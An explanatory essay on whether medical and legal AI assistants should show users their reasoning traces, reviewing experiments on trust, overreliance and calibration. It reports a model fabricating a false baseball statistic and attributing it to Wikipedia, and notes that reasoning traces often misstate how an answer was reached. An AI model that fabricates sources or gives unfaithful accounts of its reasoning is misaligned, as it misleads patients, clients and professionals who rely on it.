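# Should medical and legal AI assistants show users their reasoning?

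## Reasoning traces and what an assistant can show instead

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. For a hard question, the trace can be thousands of words long and include false starts, and the assistant's developer decides how much of it users see. Doctors, patients, lawyers and people handling their own legal cases all use assistants built on these models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. A wrong answer can harm someone's health or lose them their case, and many users have little to judge the answer by except what the assistant displays.

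### How a trace comes about and what it does

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a likely next token from all the text so far. A reasoning model does the same but is trained differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one training method. The company's engineers gave an early version, R1-Zero, a template with one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer. They then set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded an attempt if the final answer was correct and the markers were in place. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, but the traces still grew longer, and R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

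R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained the later R1 model with examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language to make its traces easier for people to read. It found that the language reward slightly lowered performance.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why writing things down helps any transformer, the design behind most language models. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence. To get more, the model has to write a token and read it back in. The paper proves that replacing the trace with filler lowers accuracy to the best level that a fixed number of steps can reach on that task. The researchers tested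 this with a puzzle that resembles following five cups through a long series of rearrangements. Small models that wrote down the running result after each move solved the puzzle at every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. On two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

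None of this requires anyone to read the trace, since an assistant gives the same answer whether it shows the trace or hides it. The proof also doesn't require the trace to be legible or faithful. A faithful trace reports what actually produced the answer, and traces often fail to do this.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that chain-of-thought reasoning produced gains on tasks that need long sequential computation, but none on tasks that a single pass can handle. A question about two drugs mostly requires recalling the right facts, with a step or two in between, so a trace probably helps less with it than with a mathematics problem. If the model recalls a fact wrongly early on, the later steps build on the mistake.

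### One wrong answer, displayed six ways

Suppose someone asks whether a woman who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, can keep taking it during a week of the antibiotic clarithromycin. The assistant wrongly says yes because the model has confused clarithromycin with azithromycin, another antibiotic in the macrolide family. Azithromycin does not block CYP3A4, the liver enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, and patients can take it with statins. Clarithromycin does block the enzyme, and studies cited in *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* found that taking it with simvastatin raises the body's exposure to the statin about tenfold. The excess can damage muscle. In rare cases muscle fibres break down and their contents injure the kidneys, which can be fatal. Under the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*,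 a patient who must have clarithromycin has to stop simvastatin for the length of the course.

The example is invented, and a current assistant would probably get it right. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models do well on common interaction questions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. Real errors tend to be more mundane and harder to notice. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, researchers asked the chatbot Doubao about taking the HIV drug rilpivirine with antacids, and it said to separate the doses by 2 hours, when guidelines require 4.

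A bare answer contains only a conclusion, such as "Yes, she can continue simvastatin." The reader can accept it or look it up.

A full trace is the whole intermediate text, unedited. Here it might start with the facts that clarithromycin is a macrolide and that some macrolides block CYP3A4. It might then go back and forth on whether clarithromycin or azithromycin is the safe one, state that the newer macrolides are all harmless, and conclude that the patient can continue. The reader can see both the false premise and the hesitation just before it, but may have to read a page or more to find either.

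A trace summary is a condensed version of the reasoning trace, usually written with the help of a second model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five of the six displays on science and mathematics exam questions. To produce the summaries, they used a smaller model to cut each trace to under 250 words. They note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces. In the simvastatin case, a summary would probably keep the claim that newer macrolides do not affect CYP3A4, because the conclusion depends on it, but might well omit the hesitation.

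A model writes an after-the-fact explanation once the answer already exists. Palod and colleagues gave a model a question and another model's answer, and instructed it to explain why the answer was correct. That instruction assumes the answer is correct, which is what the reader needs to find out. For simvastatin, the explanation might describe how short the course is and how well patients tolerate newer antibiotics. It might leave out CYP3A4, the detail most likely to help the reader catch the mistake. A step-by-step explanation, by contrast, is written by an ordinary language model as part of its reply when prompted to reason aloud. It looks much like a trace, but it does not come from a reasoning model's work before the answer.

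Palod and colleagues asked the model for a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect. The enzyme would have a fair chance of appearing in the second list. But the model also fills the second list when the answer is right, so a reader has to tell real objections from padding. In one of their examples, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the reasons against it are mainly mistakes that somebody could have made, such as forgetting to halve a quantity.

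Source citations send the reader outside the model's output. A link to *Simvastatin* (2012), in the UK government's medicines bulletin Drug Safety Update, would lead her to a table that lists clarithromycin among the drugs patients must not combine with simvastatin, and she would see that the answer was wrong. But an assistant that has confused two antibiotics may well link to a genuine though irrelevant page about azithromycin. According to the experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even where the support is weak.

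### Four readers and what each can check

A clinician has the best chance of judging the simvastatin answer. She knows what CYP3A4 is and could check the answer in a prescribing reference in a minute, but she may not do so. People tend to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, a tendency called automation bias that researchers first described in aviation and later in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues to provide the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers,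 it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were staged, so the figures do not transfer directly to a working clinic, but they make it hard to assume that expertise alone protects against automation bias.

A patient can do less. She could open the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* page for clarithromycin and find simvastatin listed by name, with advice to tell her doctor, which would be enough to make her doubt the answer. She couldn't judge a sentence about liver enzymes. Bean and colleagues measured how well lay people sort good suggestions from bad in a trial where 1,298 UK participants worked through invented medical scenarios. Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The same models working alone named one in 94.9% of cases. Participants did worse partly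 because they left out symptoms and partly because they struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. Of the conditions they kept in their final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the 34.0% of the chatbots' suggestions that were correct. The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's. Better models would make fewer bad suggestions, but that would not by itself make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

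Similarly, a lawyer is better able to check a legal assistant's sources than a person without a lawyer. Suppose an assistant applies the time limit for one kind of claim to another and cites a real judgment in support. A lawyer can read the judgment, see that it concerns the wrong kind of claim, and check whether a later court has overruled it. A person without a lawyer may find the judgment but will struggle to tell whether it binds the court or fits the facts.

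Clinicians and lawyers can check both the reasoning steps and the sources if they take the time, while patients and people without a lawyer can mostly check only whether a source matches the answer. Evidence from medicine supports distinguishing users by their ability to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify.

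### The dispute over showing the trace

A reasoning trace gives the reader specific claims to check, not just a conclusion. A pharmacist who reads that clarithromycin does not affect CYP3A4 knows at once that something has gone wrong. The pharmacist can catch this error even if the trace is a poor record of how the model reached its answer, because the claim about the drug is false either way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* expresses the same hope for physicians, that explanations can help them understand and verify the grounds for a diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that a trace's layout affects how people check it. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive visualisations of traces, participants with a raw trace searched for the answer and checked that, which was demanding. With a visualisation, they audited the whole process, identifying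 strategies and redundant steps.

The argument applies not only to the end user, who reads the output, but also to the affected person, whom the decision is about and who may never see the assistant. If an insurer refuses a patient a drug on an assistant's advice, she can dispute a stated reason, such as one based on a misread dose in her records, but she has little to dispute if the insurer gives no reason. Lawyers call this practical ability to challenge a decision on its grounds contestability, and it requires that somebody can see those grounds.

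One argument against showing reasoning traces is that training a model by rewarding its final answer does not ensure that a convincing trace leads to a correct answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments that found only a loose correlation between the two. A reader who cannot check the step about CYP3A4 still has to decide whether to trust the answer, so she judges the trace by its technical vocabulary, length and apparent double-checking. The hesitation over the two antibiotics may look like diligence to her. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research showing that users often rely on surface plausibility rather than correctness. On this view, showing the trace does the most harm to the people least able to catch the error, and hiding it does not make the answer less accurate, because the model has already benefited from writing it.

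Neither argument refutes the other, because the pharmacist and the patient can read the same trace with opposite results. The two camps differ mostly in their guesses about how often real readers test a step instead of reading past it, and experiments can measure how often they do.

### Acceptance rates and calibration

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can rise without people judging the assistant's answers any better. The main measures are therefore the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, meaning the share of each that people accept. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a good display raises the first rate relative to the second.

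Overall accuracy can hide a failure to do this. In an invented example, a user judges 100 answers from an assistant, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with persuasive ones.

| | Bare answer | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 64 | 84 |
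| Correct judgments (of 100) | 68 | 80 |

With the explanation, people rely on the assistant more and make 12 more correct judgments, which would look like a success in most product tests. They also accept 50% more wrong answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is 30 points in both columns, so the explanation has not helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It has made them more likely to accept either kind, which raises accuracy here because the assistant is right four times in five. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and $R$ and $W$ are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then accuracy is $pR + (1-p)(1-W)$. When $p$ is one half, the same acceptance rates give 65 correct judgments per 100 in both columns, and when $p$ is lower, the explanation makes people less accurate.

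The explanation prevents 16 needless rejections but adds 4 accepted errors, so it does net harm if an accepted error is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection. That is plausible for drug interactions, where a needless rejection may lead to a call to a pharmacist and an accepted error may put someone in hospital. Palod and colleagues observed a milder version of this pattern among real participants using an assistant that was right half the time. After-the-fact explanations raised accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%.

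Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compute it as mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive score means overconfidence. If the readers in the table were 73% confident on average with bare answers and 90% confident with explanations, their scores would be 0.05 and 0.10. They would be both more accurate and more overconfident with explanations. Someone who reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time gets a perfect score of zero without knowing which judgments are wrong, so Fernandes and colleagues also check whether confidence is higher on correct responses than on incorrect ones.

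### Where the worry began

The suspicion that explanations persuade more than they inform predates reasoning models. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from the law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that workers would gain little by always agreeing with it. Workers with AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, and they did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an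 explanation of its preferred answer did worse on beer reviews and law school questions. They did better on book reviews, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided. The AI was a text classifier of a kind older than today's assistants, and one of the researchers wrote the arguments for the law school questions. Bansal and colleagues also warned that their results might not carry over to expert users in fields such as medical diagnosis.

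## Science answers and hiring decisions judged with and without a trace

Since Bansal and colleagues' study, two experiments have given lay readers text from reasoning models. In one, published in May 2026, Palod and colleagues had people judge answers to science problems that most of them could not solve, so they had to rely almost entirely on what they were shown. In the other, from November 2025, people playing hiring managers had information about each candidate that the AI did not have. A patient asking about simvastatin is in much the same position as the people judging science answers, while a clinician who has just examined her is closer to the hiring managers.

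### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues took physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes, and recruited people online who lacked the expertise to solve them. Each person saw eight problems, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. For each problem, participants first reported whether they knew how to solve it, then saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. They earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment. Each person saw only one of five displays. Each display had 24 or 25 readers, so each row below is based on 192 or 200 judgments.

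| Display | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right (precision) | Correct judgments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Trace summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.4% | 57.5% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
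| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% |

With half the answers wrong, the earlier formula for accuracy becomes $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + 1 - W)$, so $W$ is $1 + R - 2A$. For the full trace, that is 1 + 0.750 − 1.210, or 54.0%. (The paper's main table prints accuracies up to 1.3 points away from these, such as 53.8% for the bare answer. The figures here are the ones that fit its acceptance rates.)

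In the pooled figures, showing the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so the gap between the two rates grew from 6 points with the bare answer to 21 with the trace. This doesn't really support the claim in Palod and colleagues' abstract that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The claim fits after-the-fact explanations somewhat better, since they did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right ones far more, by 14 points.

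The experiment is too small to show whether traces make people accept more wrong answers. If every judgment is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on acceptance is roughly a rise of 2 to 28 points for right answers, and from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14 for wrong ones. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and people differ in how readily they accept answers.

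The paper's significance tests compare each display with the two-sided explanation, so they do not help much in comparing the trace with the bare answer. The odds that a reader accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 times as high with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.14). The ratio for the bare answer was almost the same, at 1.39.

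The results are more surprising when split by what people said they knew. On problems they had no idea how to solve, readers with a bare answer judged 46.7% correctly. Readers with the full trace judged 58.9% correctly, the best result of the five displays, and the share of their accepted answers that were wrong was also the smallest. This doesn't fit the idea that traces do most harm to the people least able to check them. The trace summary did worst among people who thought they could solve the problem given more time. They judged 51.8% correctly with a summary, 61.7% with the full trace and 64.0% with a two-sided explanation. But splitting some 200 judgments three ways leaves small groups, so the order of the displays could easily change in a repeat.

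A trace may help people who cannot follow the physics by giving them a crude warning when the reasoning is going badly. After each problem, participants reported whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, since most of the answers behind unhelpful traces were wrong. With trace summaries, accuracy was about the same whether or not people found the summary helpful (57.0% and 58.3%), as we would expect if condensing a trace removes the signs of trouble. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had already rejected an answer may have rated its trace lower for that reason.

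Readers rated 56.5% of the traces helpful, the lowest share for any display, compared with 83.0% of after-the-fact explanations, even though a model wrote those explanations without access to the original reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) likewise found that people had more trouble following the traces of DeepSeek's R1 model than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of them. A company that chose its display by users' helpfulness ratings would choose after-the-fact explanations, but of the displays in the table, readers accepted wrong answers most often with those.

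Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch on easier material. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 to write solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, planted a single error in some of them, and asked 50 people recruited from university classes to find it. With plain step-by-step explanations, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound ones. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Each person saw each format only once in this task, so the rates are based on at most 50 judgments per format.

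The explanations were ordinary ones of about four steps, many participants could have solved the problems themselves, and the researchers had told them to look for a mistake. People can evidently find an error in written reasoning under those conditions, but a patient reading a page about liver enzymes has none of these advantages.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Readers rejected more wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with any other format. With the bare answer, they accepted 110 of 192 answers, of which 58 were right and 52 wrong. With arguments on both sides, they again accepted 110 of 192, but 65 were right and 45 wrong, so they chose slightly better without becoming more or less trusting overall.

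Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is too strong, because the full trace produced the same accuracy and the same gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. People accepted more wrong answers with the trace and rejected more right ones with the two-sided explanation.

The statistical evidence for the two-sided explanation is also weaker than it first appears. In the paper's main model, the two-sided explanation led to higher accuracy than the bare answer (p = 0.032), and readers of the after-the-fact explanation had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). But Palod and colleagues ran twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither result would survive a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.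 In a simpler analysis in the same paper, the gain in accuracy over the bare answer was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

An earlier experiment found a larger benefit and a clear drawback. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge the truth of claims that other people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool readers. Some workers saw a one-sided explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict. Others saw its best case for the claim next to its best case against, with no verdict.

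| Share of claims judged correctly | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people judged claims less accurately with its one-sided explanation than with no help, and more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with no help. When GPT-3.5 was right, accuracy was 14 points lower with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one, because people had to work out which side to believe instead of just accepting a verdict. On these figures, the one-sided explanation leads to more correct judgments overall when the model is right more than about 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims.

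The workers' comments suggest that in 41.8% of cases they chose whichever side seemed more convincing. This failed when the model made things up. Asked to support a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, GPT-3.5 repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, and some people believed it. In another 26.9% of cases, both sides reached the same conclusion because the model couldn't make a case for the other one. Such agreement is a useful clue, but it depends on the model being bad at arguing for falsehoods. Today's models argue much better than GPT-3.5 did, so it is probably rarer now.

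Current assistants are also right far more than half the time, which changes the trade-off between the displays in Palod and colleagues' table. If an assistant were right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the acceptance rates stayed the same, switching from the full trace to a two-sided explanation would prevent about 7 accepted errors and cause about 66 needless rejections. The switch would be worthwhile only if an accepted error were more than nine times as bad as a needless rejection. An error about a dangerous drug combination might well be that bad, but an error about whether to take a tablet with food would not. In practice, the acceptance rates would change, since people who find an assistant reliable will presumably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is better than the bare answer however accurate the assistant is, because readers in this sample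 accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with it.

A more radical version of the idea, called evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and presents evidence for and against each option. For the woman on simvastatin, the options might be to continue both drugs, pause the statin, or ask for azithromycin instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups evaluative AI with methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, rather than with methods that help them understand how reliable the system is. It suits a prescriber who was going to weigh the options anyway, but it may leave a patient still not knowing whether to take tonight's tablet.

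Si and colleagues did not find two-sided explanations significantly better than the relevant Wikipedia passages alone, as the last row of the table suggests. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation. Adding the passages to a one-sided explanation did not clearly help either. When the explanation was wrong, people given both the explanation and the passages judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people given only the passages. The benefit seems to come from reading the evidence without a verdict attached, which a citation under a finished answer does not offer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation but only 35% when it had one.

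### Knowledge that only the reader has

All these experiments examine whether people can spot an error in the AI's output. But an answer can also be wrong because the AI lacked a fact that the reader has. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect of showing reasoning in that situation. They registered their design in advance and recruited 752 people online, more than half of whom had some hiring experience.

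Participants decided whether to hire job candidates, who were each scored from 1 to 5 on education and on experience. Both the participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ten past decisions to learn from. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Every correct decision earned 7.5 cents. After 20 candidates, the researchers added a third score, personality fit, that only the participants could see. It represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score.

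A formula determined the correct decisions, giving personality fit the most weight (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would do better than people who had two scores and worse than people who had three. A sensible participant should therefore rely on the AI for the first 20 candidates and overrule it more often for the next 20.

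One group saw only a spinner with a note that the AI was thinking. A second saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, two scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, three scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the third score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

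All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had private knowledge, and their decisions improved a great deal. But agreement fell by about 9 points in the groups that saw reasoning, compared with 11.5 in the group that did not. The groups that saw reasoning also gained significantly less accuracy (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and 0.002 for extensive). Chen and colleagues describe this as crowding out, meaning that the displayed reasoning takes up some of the influence that the person's own knowledge should have had. Shortening the text did not solve the problem, since agreement with the AI was about the same after one paragraph as after three.

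These effects are small. Four points of extra agreement is less than one candidate in 20. The difference in accuracy gain is also harder to interpret, because gain is measured between two phases. With only two scores, displayed reasoning had modestly improved people's accuracy, since it made them follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. A group that starts higher has less to gain, so part of its smaller gain may be due to its higher starting accuracy. The agreement figures for the second phase avoid this problem and support the same conclusion.

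Participants also read a rewritten version of the reasoning instead of a full trace. Chen and colleagues considered Gemini's reasoning too long to display, so they had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons for the final decision, in the first person, as if it were still working it out. For the brief version, they told it to avoid any conclusion like "difficult to decide". They note that the reasoning of these models naturally contains signs of inconsistency and uncertainty. The rewriting would have removed most of these signs, and the resulting summary read like an after-the-fact explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about polished, one-sided summaries, but it can't show whether a full trace, with its hesitations left in, would crowd out private knowledge to the same degree.

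The result is worrying for professionals because it did not depend on the displayed reasoning being false. In one case, the AI noted that the firm had once turned down a candidate with the same experience and a much better education, and concluded that it should not hire this one. That was a fair argument given the two scores the AI had. A participant who checked every step would have found nothing wrong, but might still have needed to overrule the AI because the candidate scored 5 for personality fit, which the displayed reasoning did not mention.

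Clinicians regularly have facts of this kind. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) looked for them in emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals can use a risk score with nine inputs to make this decision. The researchers paired patients whose inputs were nearly identical, then repeatedly swapped the physicians' decisions at random within the pairs. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swapped decisions should have matched what the patients turned out to need about as well as the real ones did. The real decisions matched better, so the physicians appear to have used other information, such as what they learned by talking to the patient. The risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians overall, but a physician can still be right to overrule it for a particular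 patient.

The same goes for a lawyer who has met the client. Suppose the lawyer noticed that the client was unsure of the date she was dismissed, but the assistant has only the written statement and accepts the date in it. The assistant can then give a correctly reasoned explanation of the time limit that counts from the wrong day. Patients may also leave out things only they know, as participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did with some of their symptoms. A patient who then reads fluent reasoning based on the symptoms she did mention may be less likely to think of the others.

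An invented hiring task leaves out much of what happens in a clinic or a law office. Participants received their private knowledge as a neat score, were trained to use it, and knew for certain that the AI didn't have it. A clinician's impression that a patient looks unwell is vaguer and sometimes wrong, and when it is wrong, deferring to the AI would be better. Clinicians also often don't know what an assistant has taken into account, which could make crowding out worse than in the experiment, though a display listing the facts the assistant used could make it milder. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might resist the AI's reasoning because they trust their own knowledge, or might find it more persuasive if it used the jargon of their field.

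Participants also could not reply. A clinician using a real assistant can tell it something only she knows, such as that the patient takes twice the recorded dose, and ask again. But she first has to notice that a plausible argument for the answer leaves out that dose.

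## Traces, summaries and bare answers on law school admission questions

In an experiment that Fernandes and colleagues published in May 2026, 559 American adults worked through ten logical reasoning questions with a chatbot they could question. The researchers varied how much of the model's reasoning the chatbot displayed. The questions were in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which tests how well people follow an argument and requires no knowledge of law. In one, participants read Voltaire's remark that "common sense is not so common" and chose the statement that most closely paralleled it. The options included "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big" and "Good people may not necessarily have good sense". The shrimp option is probably the intended answer, because it also describes something that may lack the quality in its name, but the other option repeats the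 word "sense" and could easily mislead a hurried reader.

Each participant had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, with no upper limit. Of the participants, 187 got a bare answer, 183 got a full trace followed by a button that revealed the final answer, and 189 got a trace summary with the answer directly below it. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many of the ten questions they had got right. The researchers promised a small bonus for an exact estimate.

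They also picked questions on which the two models they used, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, were each right five times out of ten. A participant who copied the model every time would therefore score about 5.

| | Bare answer | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Correct answers (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
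| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Mean confidence per question (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Calibration (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average length of session | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

Fernandes and colleagues preregistered their predictions. They expected traces of either kind to raise scores, and summaries to give people the most accurate view of their own performance. Neither happened, but traces did raise trust, as predicted.

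### Lower scores, same estimates

People in all three groups thought they had got about eight questions right. Those who saw the full trace overestimated their scores the most, but only because they scored lower. Their estimates and their confidence on each question were almost identical to those of people who saw a bare answer. Fernandes and colleagues write that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance, but these figures are better described as showing that people did worse and didn't notice. The gap in overestimation between the two groups was twice as large in the preliminary figures that Fernandes and colleagues presented at a workshop in April. They then excluded ten more participants, for reasons that included giving estimates higher than the number of questions.

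Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, whatever they saw. If we randomly pick one correct and one incorrect answer from the same participant, the correct one has the higher confidence rating 58.6% of the time with a bare answer, 56.2% with a full trace and 58.7% with a summary (counting ties as half). If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%.

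The researchers also computed the Brier score, which is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and someone who left the slider at 50 for every question would score 0.25. The three groups averaged 0.289, 0.342 and 0.296, all worse than 0.25.

### Other differences between the groups

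The drop from 6.18 to 5.46 is too large to be due to chance, but the full-trace group also used a different model. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues gave this group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. Both models got five of the ten questions right, but participants were chatting with a live model, and GPT-5 may have been more likely to correct itself when someone objected to a wrong answer. The two models may also have differed in how convincing they made a wrong answer sound, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

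The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers added the button to encourage people to settle on their own answer first. They argue that this should have helped, so the trace may have done more harm than they measured. That is possible, but the button also made the model's conclusion easier to miss. Someone who misread a long trace and then skipped the button would have been wrong about what the model recommended.

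Total scores don't show whether the full-trace group accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones, because they combine the five questions the models got right with the five they got wrong. In the smaller experiment by Palod and colleagues, which varied the display without changing the answers, people did somewhat better with a full trace than with a bare answer. Together, the two experiments do not establish that a full trace makes people worse at judging answers.

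The 2026 experiment also can't show whether any of the three displays was better than no AI, because every participant used AI. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence on this. In that study, 246 people answered 20 LSAT questions with access to GPT-4o. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but overestimated their scores by four points. The overestimation therefore existed before AI systems showed reasoning traces, and a bare answer is enough to produce it.

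### Pleasant text and the feeling of understanding

Fernandes and colleagues attribute their results to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. When a text is coherent and pleasant to read, readers feel that they have understood the problem themselves and credit themselves with reasoning that the model supplied. Participants did enjoy the chatbot more when it displayed reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3 for how interesting and exciting it was to use, they rated it 1.32 with a full trace, 1.31 with a summary and 0.73 with a bare answer.

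To test the explanation, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. People who enjoyed the chatbot more also overestimated their scores more, even after allowing for how much they trusted it. Trust had no significant effect once the model included enjoyment.

But enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the extra overestimation with the full trace, or roughly 0.14 of a question out of 0.70. Participants also rated the chatbot after estimating their scores, so believing they had done well may have made them like it more. And if fluent text made people feel cleverer, the groups that saw reasoning should have given higher estimates, but the experiment did not find this.

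Fluency is a more natural explanation for the results with polished summaries than with full traces, which can be long and repetitive. In their workshop version, Fernandes and colleagues suggested two other explanations for the results with full traces. One was that long traces use up the attention people need for checking. The final data give this little support, since participants rated their workload at 45 out of 100 with a full trace and 44 with a bare answer. The other was anchoring, where the trace pulls readers towards one option before they have formed a view. Anchoring would explain why hiding the final answer did not help, since a trace can contain arguments for an option well before its conclusion, but the experiment did not test this.

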